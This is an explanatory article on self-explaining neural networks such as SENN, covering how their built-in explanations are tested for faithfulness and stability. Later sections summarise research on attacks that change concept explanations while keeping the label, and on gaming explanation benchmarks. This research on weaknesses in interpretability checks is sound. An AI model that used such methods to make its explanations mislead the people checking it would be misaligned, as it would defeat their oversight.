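# Self-Explaining Neural Networks: Are Built-In Explanations Stable, Local and Causally Tied to the Output?

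## What a built-in explanation is and how it can be tested

A self-explaining neural network outputs an account of what each prediction is based on and uses that account to make the prediction. The account may be a short list of weighted features, a passage from a longer text, or a map of weights over the pixels of an image. Researchers developed these networks as an alternative to explaining a trained model from the outside. They are also called self-interpretable, inherently interpretable, ante-hoc or explainable-by-design networks. Interest is strongest in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where people have to act on predictions or contest them.

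An invented classifier for tissue samples works from three findings, each graded from 0 to 1: ruggedness, irregularity of outline, and elongation. For a sample with all three at 1, the network outputs a probability of malignancy of 0.88 and three relevance scores, the weights it assigns to the findings for that sample: 3 for ruggedness, 1 for irregularity, and 0 for elongation. The network multiplies each relevance score by the value of its finding to get that finding's contribution. It then sums the contributions, subtracts a fixed offset of 2, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Here the total is 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2, and σ(2) = 0.88. The relevance scores can differ from sample to sample because a separate and possibly very large part of the network computes them from the input.

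The three numbers are a built-in explanation. A post-hoc explanation of the same prediction would come from a separate method applied to an already trained model. LIME, a well-known example, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. The classifier would have given the same answer without LIME. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, use Zachary Lipton's distinction between interpretable models, which address how the model works, and explanation methods, which address what else a user can learn from the model.

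### The range of designs

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the designs into five classes by the kind of explanation they give. Attribution-based networks assign weights to the parts of the input. Function-based networks consist of readable mathematical functions, and rule-based networks consist of logical rules. Concept-based networks pass the input through a layer of features meant to be understandable to people. Prototype-based networks compare the input with representative cases learned in training.

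Three computational forms recur across much of this range. In the first, the network multiplies concepts by relevance scores. The tissue classifier does this, as does SENN, the 2018 design that made "self-explaining" a common name. Prototype networks are closely related, since they add up weighted similarity scores. In the second form, a selector network picks part of the input, such as two sentences of a film review, and a predictor network receives only that part. In the third, every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, so for any given x the whole network reduces to one linear map, W(x)x. The entries of W(x) serve as the explanation.

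The survey describes many of these designs with a single equation, a sum of features with input-dependent coefficients, and distinguishes them by the constraint on the coefficients. SENN pushes the coefficients towards the gradient of the output. Attention makes them non-negative with a sum of one, and subset selection allows only 0 and 1. The constraint matters because the sum alone does very little to make a network understandable.

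### Faithful by construction

The case for built-in explanations starts from a weakness of post-hoc ones, which rely on a second model to approximate the original. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even near-perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the two models use the same features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an explanation model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately, even though the original does not use race.

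None of this can happen to the tissue classifier. It has no second model that could disagree with the first, and it computes the prediction from the explanation, so the explanation cannot be false about the prediction. A reader can recompute the output by hand. If the network had given ruggedness a relevance score of 1 instead of 3, the total would have been 0 and the probability 0.5. The point is even clearer for a network with a selector and a predictor, because words that never reach the predictor cannot have influenced the prediction.

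In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets on which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed measures of faithfulness. They applied those measures only to models that give every word a continuous score, because they regarded models that select a passage and discard the rest as "inherently faithful", provided the part that selects and the part that predicts are independent. For models that select a passage, they reported only task performance and agreement with the human markings.

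The argument is sound, but it shows only that the last step of the computation uses these numbers, not how the network arrived at them, what they mean, or what would happen if the input changed.

Suppose that the hidden part of the tissue classifier sets the relevance of ruggedness to 1 + 2 × elongation, the relevance of irregularity to 1, and the relevance of elongation to 0 for every sample. The explanation then lists elongation as contributing nothing. But if elongation falls from 1 to 0, the relevance of ruggedness drops from 3 to 1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.5. A second network could set the relevance of ruggedness to 1, that of irregularity to 1, and that of elongation to 2 × ruggedness. It would give the same probability as the first network for every sample, but its explanation for this one would list ruggedness 1, irregularity 1, elongation 2. Each explanation exactly describes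 the last step of its network. They disagree about which finding matters because the output depends on ruggedness and elongation jointly, and a sum has to assign that joint effect to individual findings.

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concede that a model with unconstrained input-dependent coefficients is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. They add a training penalty to keep the coefficients steady around each input. Ji and colleagues warn that giving contributions a separate structure does not guarantee that they are meaningful, because the intermediate values may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions between features.

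Rudin objects to heat maps because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it does with them. Her argument for inherently interpretable models is most persuasive for models like her recidivism example, a list of three rules about age and number of past crimes, where a reader can follow every step from input to output. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, similarly attribute the accuracy of such models' explanations to the models' simplicity. In a deep network that computes its own coefficients, the last step is readable but the earlier ones are not simple, so it seems a stretch to assume that its explanations are guaranteed to be accurate too.

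Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that inherent interpretability is a claim until somebody verifies it, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their example is attention weights, which researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) examine whether the built-in explanations of graph neural networks are faithful.

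### What there is to test

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. A doctor who expects elongation to matter would find the second tissue network's explanation more plausible than the first's, even though the two networks compute the same function.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. A judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than with no explanation. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have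 no connection with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human ratings, human-marked evidence and user performance from tests of faithfulness. Human-marked evidence can also be a poor benchmark, since *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that it does not necessarily score well on the standard faithfulness measures. A model that imitates it may therefore not score well either.

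Four narrower properties are easier to measure:

- Sufficiency: the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation changes.
- Necessity: the prediction changes when somebody removes or changes the explained part.
- Stability: similar inputs receive similar explanations.
- Locality: the explanation describes how the model behaves in a neighbourhood of the input. For images the word also covers a further requirement, that a highlighted region is the region the network used.

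Researchers usually test stability by perturbing the input slightly and comparing the two explanations, for instance by the rank correlation of their scores or the overlap of their top items. Murdoch and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite for trusting an interpretation, but it is not sufficient, since a network that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable. Testing locality requires comparing the explanation with the model's actual behaviour near the input. Around the sample above, the tissue classifier's total rises at a rate of 3 with ruggedness, 1 with irregularity and 2 with elongation. The relevance scores are 3, 1 and 0, so they match the first two rates but not the third.

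### Removal tests

The usual tests of necessity and sufficiency delete something and run the model again. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input x, and r for the part of x that the explanation picks out. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures whether the explained part is necessary. A high value is good because it means the model loses confidence when that part is removed. For sufficiency, a low value is good because it means the explained part alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

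In the first tissue network, removing a finding means setting it to 0. The network then recomputes its relevance scores, as it would for any new input. Take one finding at a time as r, starting from m(x) = 0.881:

| Finding taken as r | Contribution shown | m(x without r) | Comprehensiveness | m(r alone) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruggedness | 3 | 0.269 | 0.612 | 0.269 | 0.612 |
| Irregularity | 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.269 | 0.612 |
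| Elongation | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.762 |

Ruggedness is the main reason given in the explanation, and removing it affects the output most, so the explanation passes the necessity test. It does badly on the sufficiency test. Based on the displayed numbers, ruggedness alone should give a total of 3 − 2 = 1 and a probability of 0.731. The network gives 0.269, because without elongation the relevance of ruggedness is only 1. Elongation matters more than irregularity, even though its displayed contribution is zero.

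Whether 0.612 is a good score depends on how well a random guess would do. Naming one of the three findings at random gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.381 and an average sufficiency of 0.662, so the explanation is clearly better than chance on the first measure and barely better on the second. Real benchmarks need the same baseline. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each text by importance, removed growing shares of the top-ranked ones, and averaged the drop in probability. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts, attention weights scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness, barely above the 0.034 for random importance scores, while LIME reached 0.212. Attention did better on film reviews, with 0.129 against 0.058 for random scores.

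A more serious difficulty is that an altered input may resemble nothing in the training data. If rugged tissue always has an irregular outline, the classifier has never seen a rugged sample with a smooth one, and its answer for such a sample reflects extrapolation as much as reliance on the outline. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained enough information to classify most of them, and most of the drop came from their being unlike the original training data.

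Remove and retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from both training and test images, trains a new network from scratch, and compares the loss of accuracy with that from random deletion. Three common post-hoc methods that had seemed to work without retraining did no better than the random ranking. ROAR has two drawbacks. The retrained network is not the one that gave the explanations, and accuracy may hold up because another feature carries the same information. The first drawback is a problem for built-in explanations because the claim being tested is about how one particular trained network computes its output.

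Removal scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to game the two ERASER scores, in part by detecting which kind of input the model is receiving. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. If a model can detect that parts of a text have been removed, it can process that text differently, so its outputs may reveal nothing about how it handles complete texts.

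Such tests will turn up a counterexample for almost any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that simply calling an explanation unfaithful is of little use. They would rather know how faithful it is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space. The tissue classifier shows why the region matters. Among samples with elongation fixed at 1, its total is exactly 3 × ruggedness + irregularity − 2, and the explanation is correct in every respect. It misleads only a reader who compares samples with different elongations.

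## How SENN weights its own concepts

SENN, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, is the design closest to the tissue classifier. The classifier's three findings (ruggedness, irregularity and elongation) come from their paper, which mentions them as things doctors look for when diagnosing tumours. Ji and colleagues describe research on self-interpretable networks as fragmented, with designs tailored to specific tasks, but SENN is a general method. It starts from a model that people can read and adds capacity in steps, while trying to keep what made the model readable.

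### From a linear model to a network

The starting point is linear regression:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret a linear model. Each input xᵢ is a measurement. Each coefficient θᵢ gives the direction and size of that input's effect. The model adds these effects, so a reader can judge each term separately.

The first step lets the coefficients depend on the input, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, with a neural network computing θ(x). The varying-coefficient models of Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) are a milder version, in which the coefficients are smooth functions of other variables. The closest precursor in deep learning is *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017). In one of its tasks, classifying households as poor or not poor, a network uses a satellite image to generate the weights of a linear model, which makes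 the prediction from survey data. Urban and rural areas can therefore get different weights. In SENN, the same input determines both the coefficients and the features they multiply.

On its own, the new formula places almost no restriction on which functions the model can represent. With a single input variable, setting θ(x) = f(x)/x reproduces any function f wherever x is not zero. Keeping θ(x) nearly constant around each data point makes the model close to linear in every small region while it remains complex overall.

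The second step replaces raw inputs with concepts. People do not reason about images pixel by pixel, and explanations at the pixel level tend to be noisy. A function h turns the input into k scalar concepts, and the model becomes

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is its relevance score. The concepts can be totals over groups of inputs, distances to stored examples, or features that experts design or the network learns. If the inputs are already meaningful, as in a table of patient data, h(x) = x is enough. A classifier with several classes computes a separate relevance score for each concept and class, and the explanation normally shows the scores for the predicted class. The blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by a student who re-implemented the design with Hussain, Hoenes and Bardarov, warns against reading these scores alone,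 because a positive relevance score lowers the output when the concept's value is negative.

The third step allows an aggregator g other than the sum. It must not depend on the order of the contributions or multiply them together, and it must preserve their signs and relative sizes. The full definition of a self-explaining model is

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

under five conditions:

- P1: g is monotone and completely additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each take one contribution.
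- P2: g never falls when a contribution zᵢ = θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) rises, so ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0.
- P3: θ is locally difference-bounded by h.
- P4: each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- P5: k is small.

The explanation is the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). Ordinary linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers also fit the definition, but a model is called a SENN when a neural network computes θ. Choosing the sum, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did in all their experiments, automatically satisfies P1 and P2. P5 only requires choosing a small k. P4 has no mathematical content, and whether it holds depends on the application and the reader. Training has to enforce the remaining condition, P3.

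### Keeping the relevance scores steady

Local difference-boundedness means that for every input x₀ there are numbers δ > 0 and L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ

P3 requires that, within distance δ of x₀, the relevance scores change by at most L times as much as the concepts do. Ordinary Lipschitz continuity would instead limit the change in the scores relative to the change in the input. If an input in this range has exactly the same concept values as x₀, P3 implies that it also has the same relevance scores. The values of δ and L can differ from one x₀ to another, because very different inputs need not have similar explanations.

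P3 rules out little by itself, because the size of L matters and the definition sets no limit on it. When h(x) = x, practically any network in common use satisfies P3, since the network's output changes at a finite rate.

To get a quantity they could minimise, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered what would hold if the relevance scores really were constants. The output would then depend on x only through the concepts z = h(x), and the chain rule would give

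∇ₓf = ∇_z f · J_h(x)

where J_h(x), the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every concept with respect to every input. In a linear model the coefficients are the derivatives ∇_z f, so θ(x) should be close to ∇_z f. That is hard to enforce directly. They therefore put θ(x) in place of ∇_z f and penalised the mismatch:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

Standard software can compute every term. The penalty is meant to make θ(x) describe how the output responds to small changes in the concepts, as well as how the network adds up its total. It is thus meant to ensure locality and, with it, stability.

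When the aggregator is a sum, the product rule shows exactly what the penalty measures. The slope of the output is

∇f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

The first sum is θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x), so the penalty equals the size of the second sum. The second sum is the part of the slope that comes from changes in the relevance scores, which the explanation does not show.

The simplest example has one input and one concept, with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 3 the relevance score is 3 and the contribution is 3 × 3 = 9, which is the whole output. The slope of x² at that point is 6, so the penalty is |6 − 3| = 3. If x rises to 3.1, a reader who treats the relevance score as a fixed coefficient expects an output of 3 × 3.1 = 9.3. The output is 9.61, because the relevance score has also risen to 3.1. The explanation gives the exact output but only half the true slope. The network still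 satisfies all five conditions, with L = 1 everywhere.

A strong penalty also limits what the network can compute. With h(x) = x and a single input, the penalty is |x · θ′(x)|. If θ is continuous, this is zero everywhere only when θ is constant, which makes f a straight line. In the first tissue network, at the sample with all findings at 1, the slopes are 3, 1 and 2 and the relevance scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 2. The second network's penalty is also 2. Splitting the joint effect of ruggedness and elongation evenly would give relevance scores of 2, 1 and 1, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. No relevance scores can bring it to zero, because they have to add up to 4 to give the right total, while the slopes add up to 6. Training can therefore remove the penalty only by changing the function the network computes.

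SENN's penalty acts on the model, so its explanations can be both stable and correct. A post-hoc method that smooths its explanations would hide the erratic behaviour of an erratic model. In a companion workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the features that the model uses consistently.

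The penalty is only an indirect check on the relevance scores, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it a proxy. If two concepts have equal values, one relevance score can rise while the other falls by the same amount, and the sum Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x) stays at zero. This changes the explanation without changing the penalty. Training applies the penalty only at the training examples, so it constrains the slope at those points but does not guarantee anything about a neighbourhood of a given size.

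### The three parts and the full loss

A SENN has a concept encoder that computes h(x), a relevance network that computes θ(x), and an aggregator that combines them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of the capacity in the relevance network. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 channels. The relevance network has five convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels, followed by three fully connected layers.

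Most of the computation takes place in a part of the network that the explanation does not describe. A peer reviewer, in comments that NIPS (2018) published with the paper, considered this a serious flaw and argued that the design "just moves the uninterpretability" into θ. The reviewer added that a bound on small changes makes the model interpretable only very close to the current input, whereas people want to compare an input with the rest of the data. The conference accepted the paper, but the reviewer still seems right that the relevance scores do not show why the network produced those weights.

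When no expert has defined the concepts, SENN learns them along with everything else. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input, to be few and non-overlapping, and to have a meaning people can grasp. The training objective is

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

L_y is the usual classification loss, L_θ is the stability penalty, and L_h is the concept loss. The reconstruction part of L_h trains a decoder to rebuild the input from its concepts and measures the error in the result, x̂. The sparsity part pushes most concepts towards zero for any one input. The constants λ and ξ set the weights of L_θ and L_h respectively.

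Sparsity limits the number of active concepts but does not prevent them from overlapping, as the student re-implementation points out. No term in the loss rewards a concept for being understandable. After training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the few inputs on which each concept has its highest values, and the reader has to work out what those inputs have in common. The critical reviewer objected that nothing guarantees the learned features are more interpretable than the original input.

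Al-Shedivat and colleagues had already described a further problem for networks that generate the weights on their features. If the part of the input that determines the weights is enough to predict the label, the network can generate one set of weights per class and effectively ignore the features. They note this can happen when the features are derived from that same part of the input, and SENN always derives its concepts and their weights from the same input.

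Such a network could still meet SENN's conditions. Suppose it separates 7s from 2s using one concept, stroke thickness, with values between 0.9 and 1.1. The relevance network identifies the digit and assigns a relevance score of 5 to every 7 and −5 to every 2. The output is then close to 5 or −5, and its sign is always right. The relevance score is constant within each class, so the stability penalty is zero and the slope of the output with respect to thickness equals the relevance score. Yet the explanation attributes the whole decision to stroke thickness, which has no bearing on whether the digit is a 7. The reconstruction loss would discourage such an uninformative concept, but it only makes the concepts carry information about the input. The relevance network could still decide the class by itself.

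SENN's loss has no equivalent of the training term that Al-Shedivat and colleagues added to make the label hard to predict from the generated weights alone. On an artificial dataset with two classes, their network trained without the term used each of its two linear models for points of a single class. Adding the term led the network to learn linear models that separated the classes within each context.

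### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran their quantitative tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, on several small tables from the UCI repository, and on COMPAS. The COMPAS data describe defendants, and the labels are risk scores from a commercial algorithm for predicting reoffending. CIFAR-10 appears only in the appendix, with example explanations and an accuracy figure. For the UCI and COMPAS tables the concepts were the input columns, so those results don't test learned concepts.

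On MNIST, SENN reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting tested, λ = 1. On COMPAS it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered on par with regularised models of similar size. For the UCI tables they reported only that accuracy was competitive. The reviewers had complained that the submitted version gave hardly any accuracy figures. The published figures suggest that SENN's structure lowers accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. There was still no evidence from harder tasks, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola named larger image datasets, speech and language as the next step.

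The example explanations are mixed. On MNIST, one learned concept seems to correspond to diagonal strokes, and it counted strongly in favour of the predicted class for both digits shown. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly reflect dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. SENN classified one deer as a ship, and judging by the explanation, the blue background may have been responsible. This diagnosis is useful, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose the example themselves.

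### What the removal test can detect

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed one feature at a time, measured how much the probability of the predicted class dropped, and correlated these drops with the relevance scores. They compared SENN on several UCI tabular datasets with LIME and with SHAP, another post-hoc method, which scores features using an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They also applied the test to SENN's learned concepts on MNIST.

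Removing a pixel from an image requires choosing a replacement, such as black or an average value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoided this problem in SENN by setting the coefficient θᵢ to zero, and argued that this made the test more reliable. The removal is precise, but in any SENN that uses a sum as its aggregator, however it was trained, setting θᵢ to zero must lower the total by θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), which is the contribution by definition. The correlation can fall below 1 only because the test compares relevance scores with changes in probability, rather than contributions with changes in the total.

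The table shows how much this leaves out for the first tissue network. It compares setting a relevance score to zero with the earlier removal test, which sets the finding itself to zero.

| Finding | Relevance score | Drop in probability, relevance score set to 0 | Drop in probability, finding set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruggedness | 3 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Irregularity | 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Elongation | 0 | 0 | 0.381 |
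| Correlation with relevance scores | | 0.995 | 0.655 |

The explanation looks almost perfect under the coefficient test because the test misses the hidden effect of elongation. It checks only the final sum, which was not in doubt. Testing whether the output depends on the input as the explanation suggests requires changing the input or the concept and recomputing the output through the whole network.

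A catalogue of explanation metrics by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) places the 2018 test in an influential family of measures that perturb the input and compare the change in the prediction with the explanation. In most models, a feature can be removed only by changing the input. The problem arises in SENN because an internal coefficient can be set to zero instead.

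### Measuring stability in the worst case

For stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for the nearby input whose explanation differs most. Their local stability measure for an input x is

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

A lower value means a more stable explanation. For post-hoc methods, the attribution scores replace θ and the raw input replaces h(x), so the measure estimates the local Lipschitz constant of the explanation. For the x² network, the value is 1 everywhere because its relevance score and its concept always change by the same amount. Small continuous changes make no sense for data with discrete categories, such as COMPAS, so the search covers only other cases in the dataset within ε.

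The workshop paper applies the same idea to post-hoc methods alone, with ε = 0.1 in its main tests. In one example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff. The classifier's probability for that breed only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, looked very different. They caution that no single value of the measure is ideal and that it is useful mainly for comparing methods. The measure is still used, for instance in the benchmark *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024).

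Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than every other method they tried. Their conference poster shows the explanations for one image of a 7 before and after a perturbation. The relative change was 0.01 for SENN, between 0.91 and 1.66 for five post-hoc methods that produce heat maps, and 6.23 for LIME. Much of SENN's stability appears to come from the stability penalty. Without it, slight changes to the same digit produced highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, stronger penalties traded accuracy for stability, although they often saw accuracy improve as well. The student re-implementation later found a larger loss of accuracy than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported.

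Because SENN is differentiable from end to end, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to search for its worst neighbour. For the other methods they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point from the results so far, limited to 40 queries for LIME and 200 for the rest. Any search can miss the worst neighbour, so every reported value is a lower bound on the true maximum. Too few queries make a method look more stable than it is. If the gradient search worked well, the difference in search methods should therefore have favoured SENN's competitors.

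The high values for post-hoc methods are solid evidence, because each one comes from an actual neighbour with a very different explanation. SENN's low values are weaker evidence, because they mean only that the search found no neighbour with a more different explanation. A gradient search can also get stuck if the penalty has made θ almost flat around the starting point, because the gradient then gives little indication of where the relevance scores begin to change.

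The measure also complicates the comparison. If a SENN doubled all its concept values and halved all its relevance scores, its predictions would stay the same, but the measured instability would fall to a quarter because the numerator would halve and the denominator would double. A SENN can rescale its concepts because it learns them, but a heat map's pixels are fixed, so its denominator cannot change this way. On MNIST the explanations also differ in size, since SENN reports a few concept scores for each class and a heat map has 784 values, one for each pixel.

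More seriously, the measure treats only θ(x) as the explanation, although SENN's definition also includes the concept values, h(x). If an imperceptible change to an image alters h(x) greatly but θ(x) very little, the reader sees a different explanation, yet the large change in h(x) increases the denominator and lowers the measured instability. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) exploited the concept encoder's sensitivity to such changes to alter explanations without changing the predicted labels.

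## What later tests of SENN found

The stability penalty is the main difference between SENN and an ordinary deep network that ends in a weighted sum. But it measures only the combined effect of changes in the relevance scores, ‖Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖, so changes in different scores can cancel. The following examples are derived from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's published formulas and are not findings about trained networks.

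### What a zero penalty allows

Take a SENN with one input x and two concepts that both equal x, so that h(x) = (x, x). Let the relevance scores be θ(x) = (1 + s(x), 1 − s(x)), where s is any smooth function. The output is

f(x) = (1 + s(x))x + (1 − s(x))x = 2x

The function s cancels out of both the output and the penalty, so the penalty is |x·s′(x) − x·s′(x)| = 0 for every choice of s. With s(x) = 500(x − 1), the relevance scores are (1, 1) at x = 1 and (6, −4) at x = 1.01, while the output rises only from 2 to 2.02. The explanation therefore changes from two concepts that count equally in favour of the prediction to one that counts strongly in favour and one that counts strongly against.

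P3, the condition the penalty is meant to enforce, does not exclude this network either, because the network satisfies it with L = 500 and P3 sets no upper limit on L. The local stability measure would reveal the problem, since it would also be 500, but SENN's training minimises the penalty instead.

The example works only because the two concepts overlap completely. If the concepts can all vary independently, a zero penalty allows only one set of relevance scores for a given output function, because ∇f = θᵀJ_h then has a single solution for θ. Overlap between concepts therefore threatens stability as well as readability, and SENN's sparsity term does not prevent it. The loss neither rewards nor penalises a large s, so a trained SENN may never come close to this extreme.

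Separate concepts do not solve everything. Suppose that h(x) = x, with several inputs and no offset, and that the penalty is zero everywhere. Then ∇f(x) = θ(x), and since f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx,

f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx

By Euler's theorem, a differentiable function satisfies this equation exactly when f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t > 0. Such functions are called homogeneous of degree one. Doubling all the inputs doubles the output. With two or more inputs, the output can still depend on the direction of x in almost any way. For example, f(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) has zero penalty away from the origin, with relevance scores x₁/f(x) and x₂/f(x). These scores change from (1, 0) at the point (0.01, 0) to (0, 1) at the nearby point (0, 0.01).

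Some very deep networks also qualify. If every layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and then sets negative values to zero, without adding a constant, the whole network is homogeneous of degree one. Using the network's own gradient as the relevance scores would make it a SENN with zero penalty wherever the gradient exists, but would not make it easier to understand.

A zero penalty is useful when h(x) = x because it guarantees that the relevance scores equal the true slopes of the output, unlike the scores in the tissue classifier. Even so, those slopes may hold only for very small changes in the input.

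### Changing the concepts without changing the label

The penalty also leaves the concept encoder h almost unconstrained. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash exploited this to attack a SENN they had trained on MNIST with 12 concepts. They searched for a small change to an image of one digit, such as a 9, that would bring its concept values as close as possible to those of an image of another digit, such as a 2. A second term in the search discouraged any change in the predicted label. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the most effective direction without leaving a permitted range. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual in attacks on MNIST, a change of this size can add visible grey noise, but a person can still recognise the digit.

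In the example Zheng and colleagues show, the network still classified the altered image as a 9, but its concept values now resembled those of the 2. The relevance scores hardly changed. This surprised them because they had expected the relevance network to respond as if it had received a 2, and they left the question open. One possible reason is that the relevance network largely decides the class by itself, a weakness Al-Shedivat and colleagues had described. The label could then stay the same despite a large change in the concepts. The attack doesn't prove this, because it was designed to find changes that preserved the label.

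Zheng and colleagues then attacked the whole test set, using 100 random images as targets. For each test image, they recorded how close its concept values could get to those of an image from another class without changing the label. These distances were generally smaller than those between unaltered images and their nearest neighbours in the same class. An altered 9 could thus end up closer to some 2 than ordinary 9s are to each other. They plotted the distances without giving a success rate, so the results show that the attack often works but not exactly how often.

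The same thing happened with PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares an encoded image with a set of learned prototypes. Its concepts are the distances to these prototypes (15 in this experiment), and its relevance scores are constants fixed after training. The attack altered the image to increase its distances to prototypes of the correct digit and reduce its distances to the others, again with a bound of 0.3. One image of a 2 started at distances of 0.23 and 0.34 from the two prototypes for that digit. After the attack, those distances were 1.29 and 1.12 and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still predicted a 2.

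PrototypeDL can do this because its last layer weights all 15 distances, not just the smallest. The full list of distances and weights still gives the correct output. But a reader would naturally take the nearest prototype as the reason for the prediction, and so conclude that the network had called the image a 2 because it looked like a 0. Across the test set, the attack almost erased the difference between the distances to correct and incorrect prototypes.

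The local stability measure cannot detect either failure because it divides the change in θ by the change in h. The network therefore seems more stable the more the attack on SENN moves the concepts. For PrototypeDL, θ never changes, so the measure and the stability penalty are both zero at every input, which counts as perfect stability.

What is missing is a condition on the first stage, such as

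‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ M ‖x − x₀‖

with a reasonably small M. Combined with P3, it would limit the change in the relevance scores to LM times the change in the input, and it would limit the change in the concepts as well. Zheng and colleagues proposed adding a condition of this kind or training the concept encoder on attacked images. The older definition has persisted all the same. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), which uses a SENN to make decisions in a mobile network, still defines stability relative to the change in the concept vector.

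Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied the same kind of attack on concept bottleneck models. These networks learn to predict concepts that people have labelled in the training data, then predict the class from those concepts. A concept counts as present when its score passes a threshold. The attacks remove concepts, add new ones, or do both, without changing the predicted class. In a medical illustration, a slightly altered knee X-ray gets a very high score for bone spurs, although the predicted disease severity does not change. A doctor who trusted the explanation might treat a problem the patient doesn't have.

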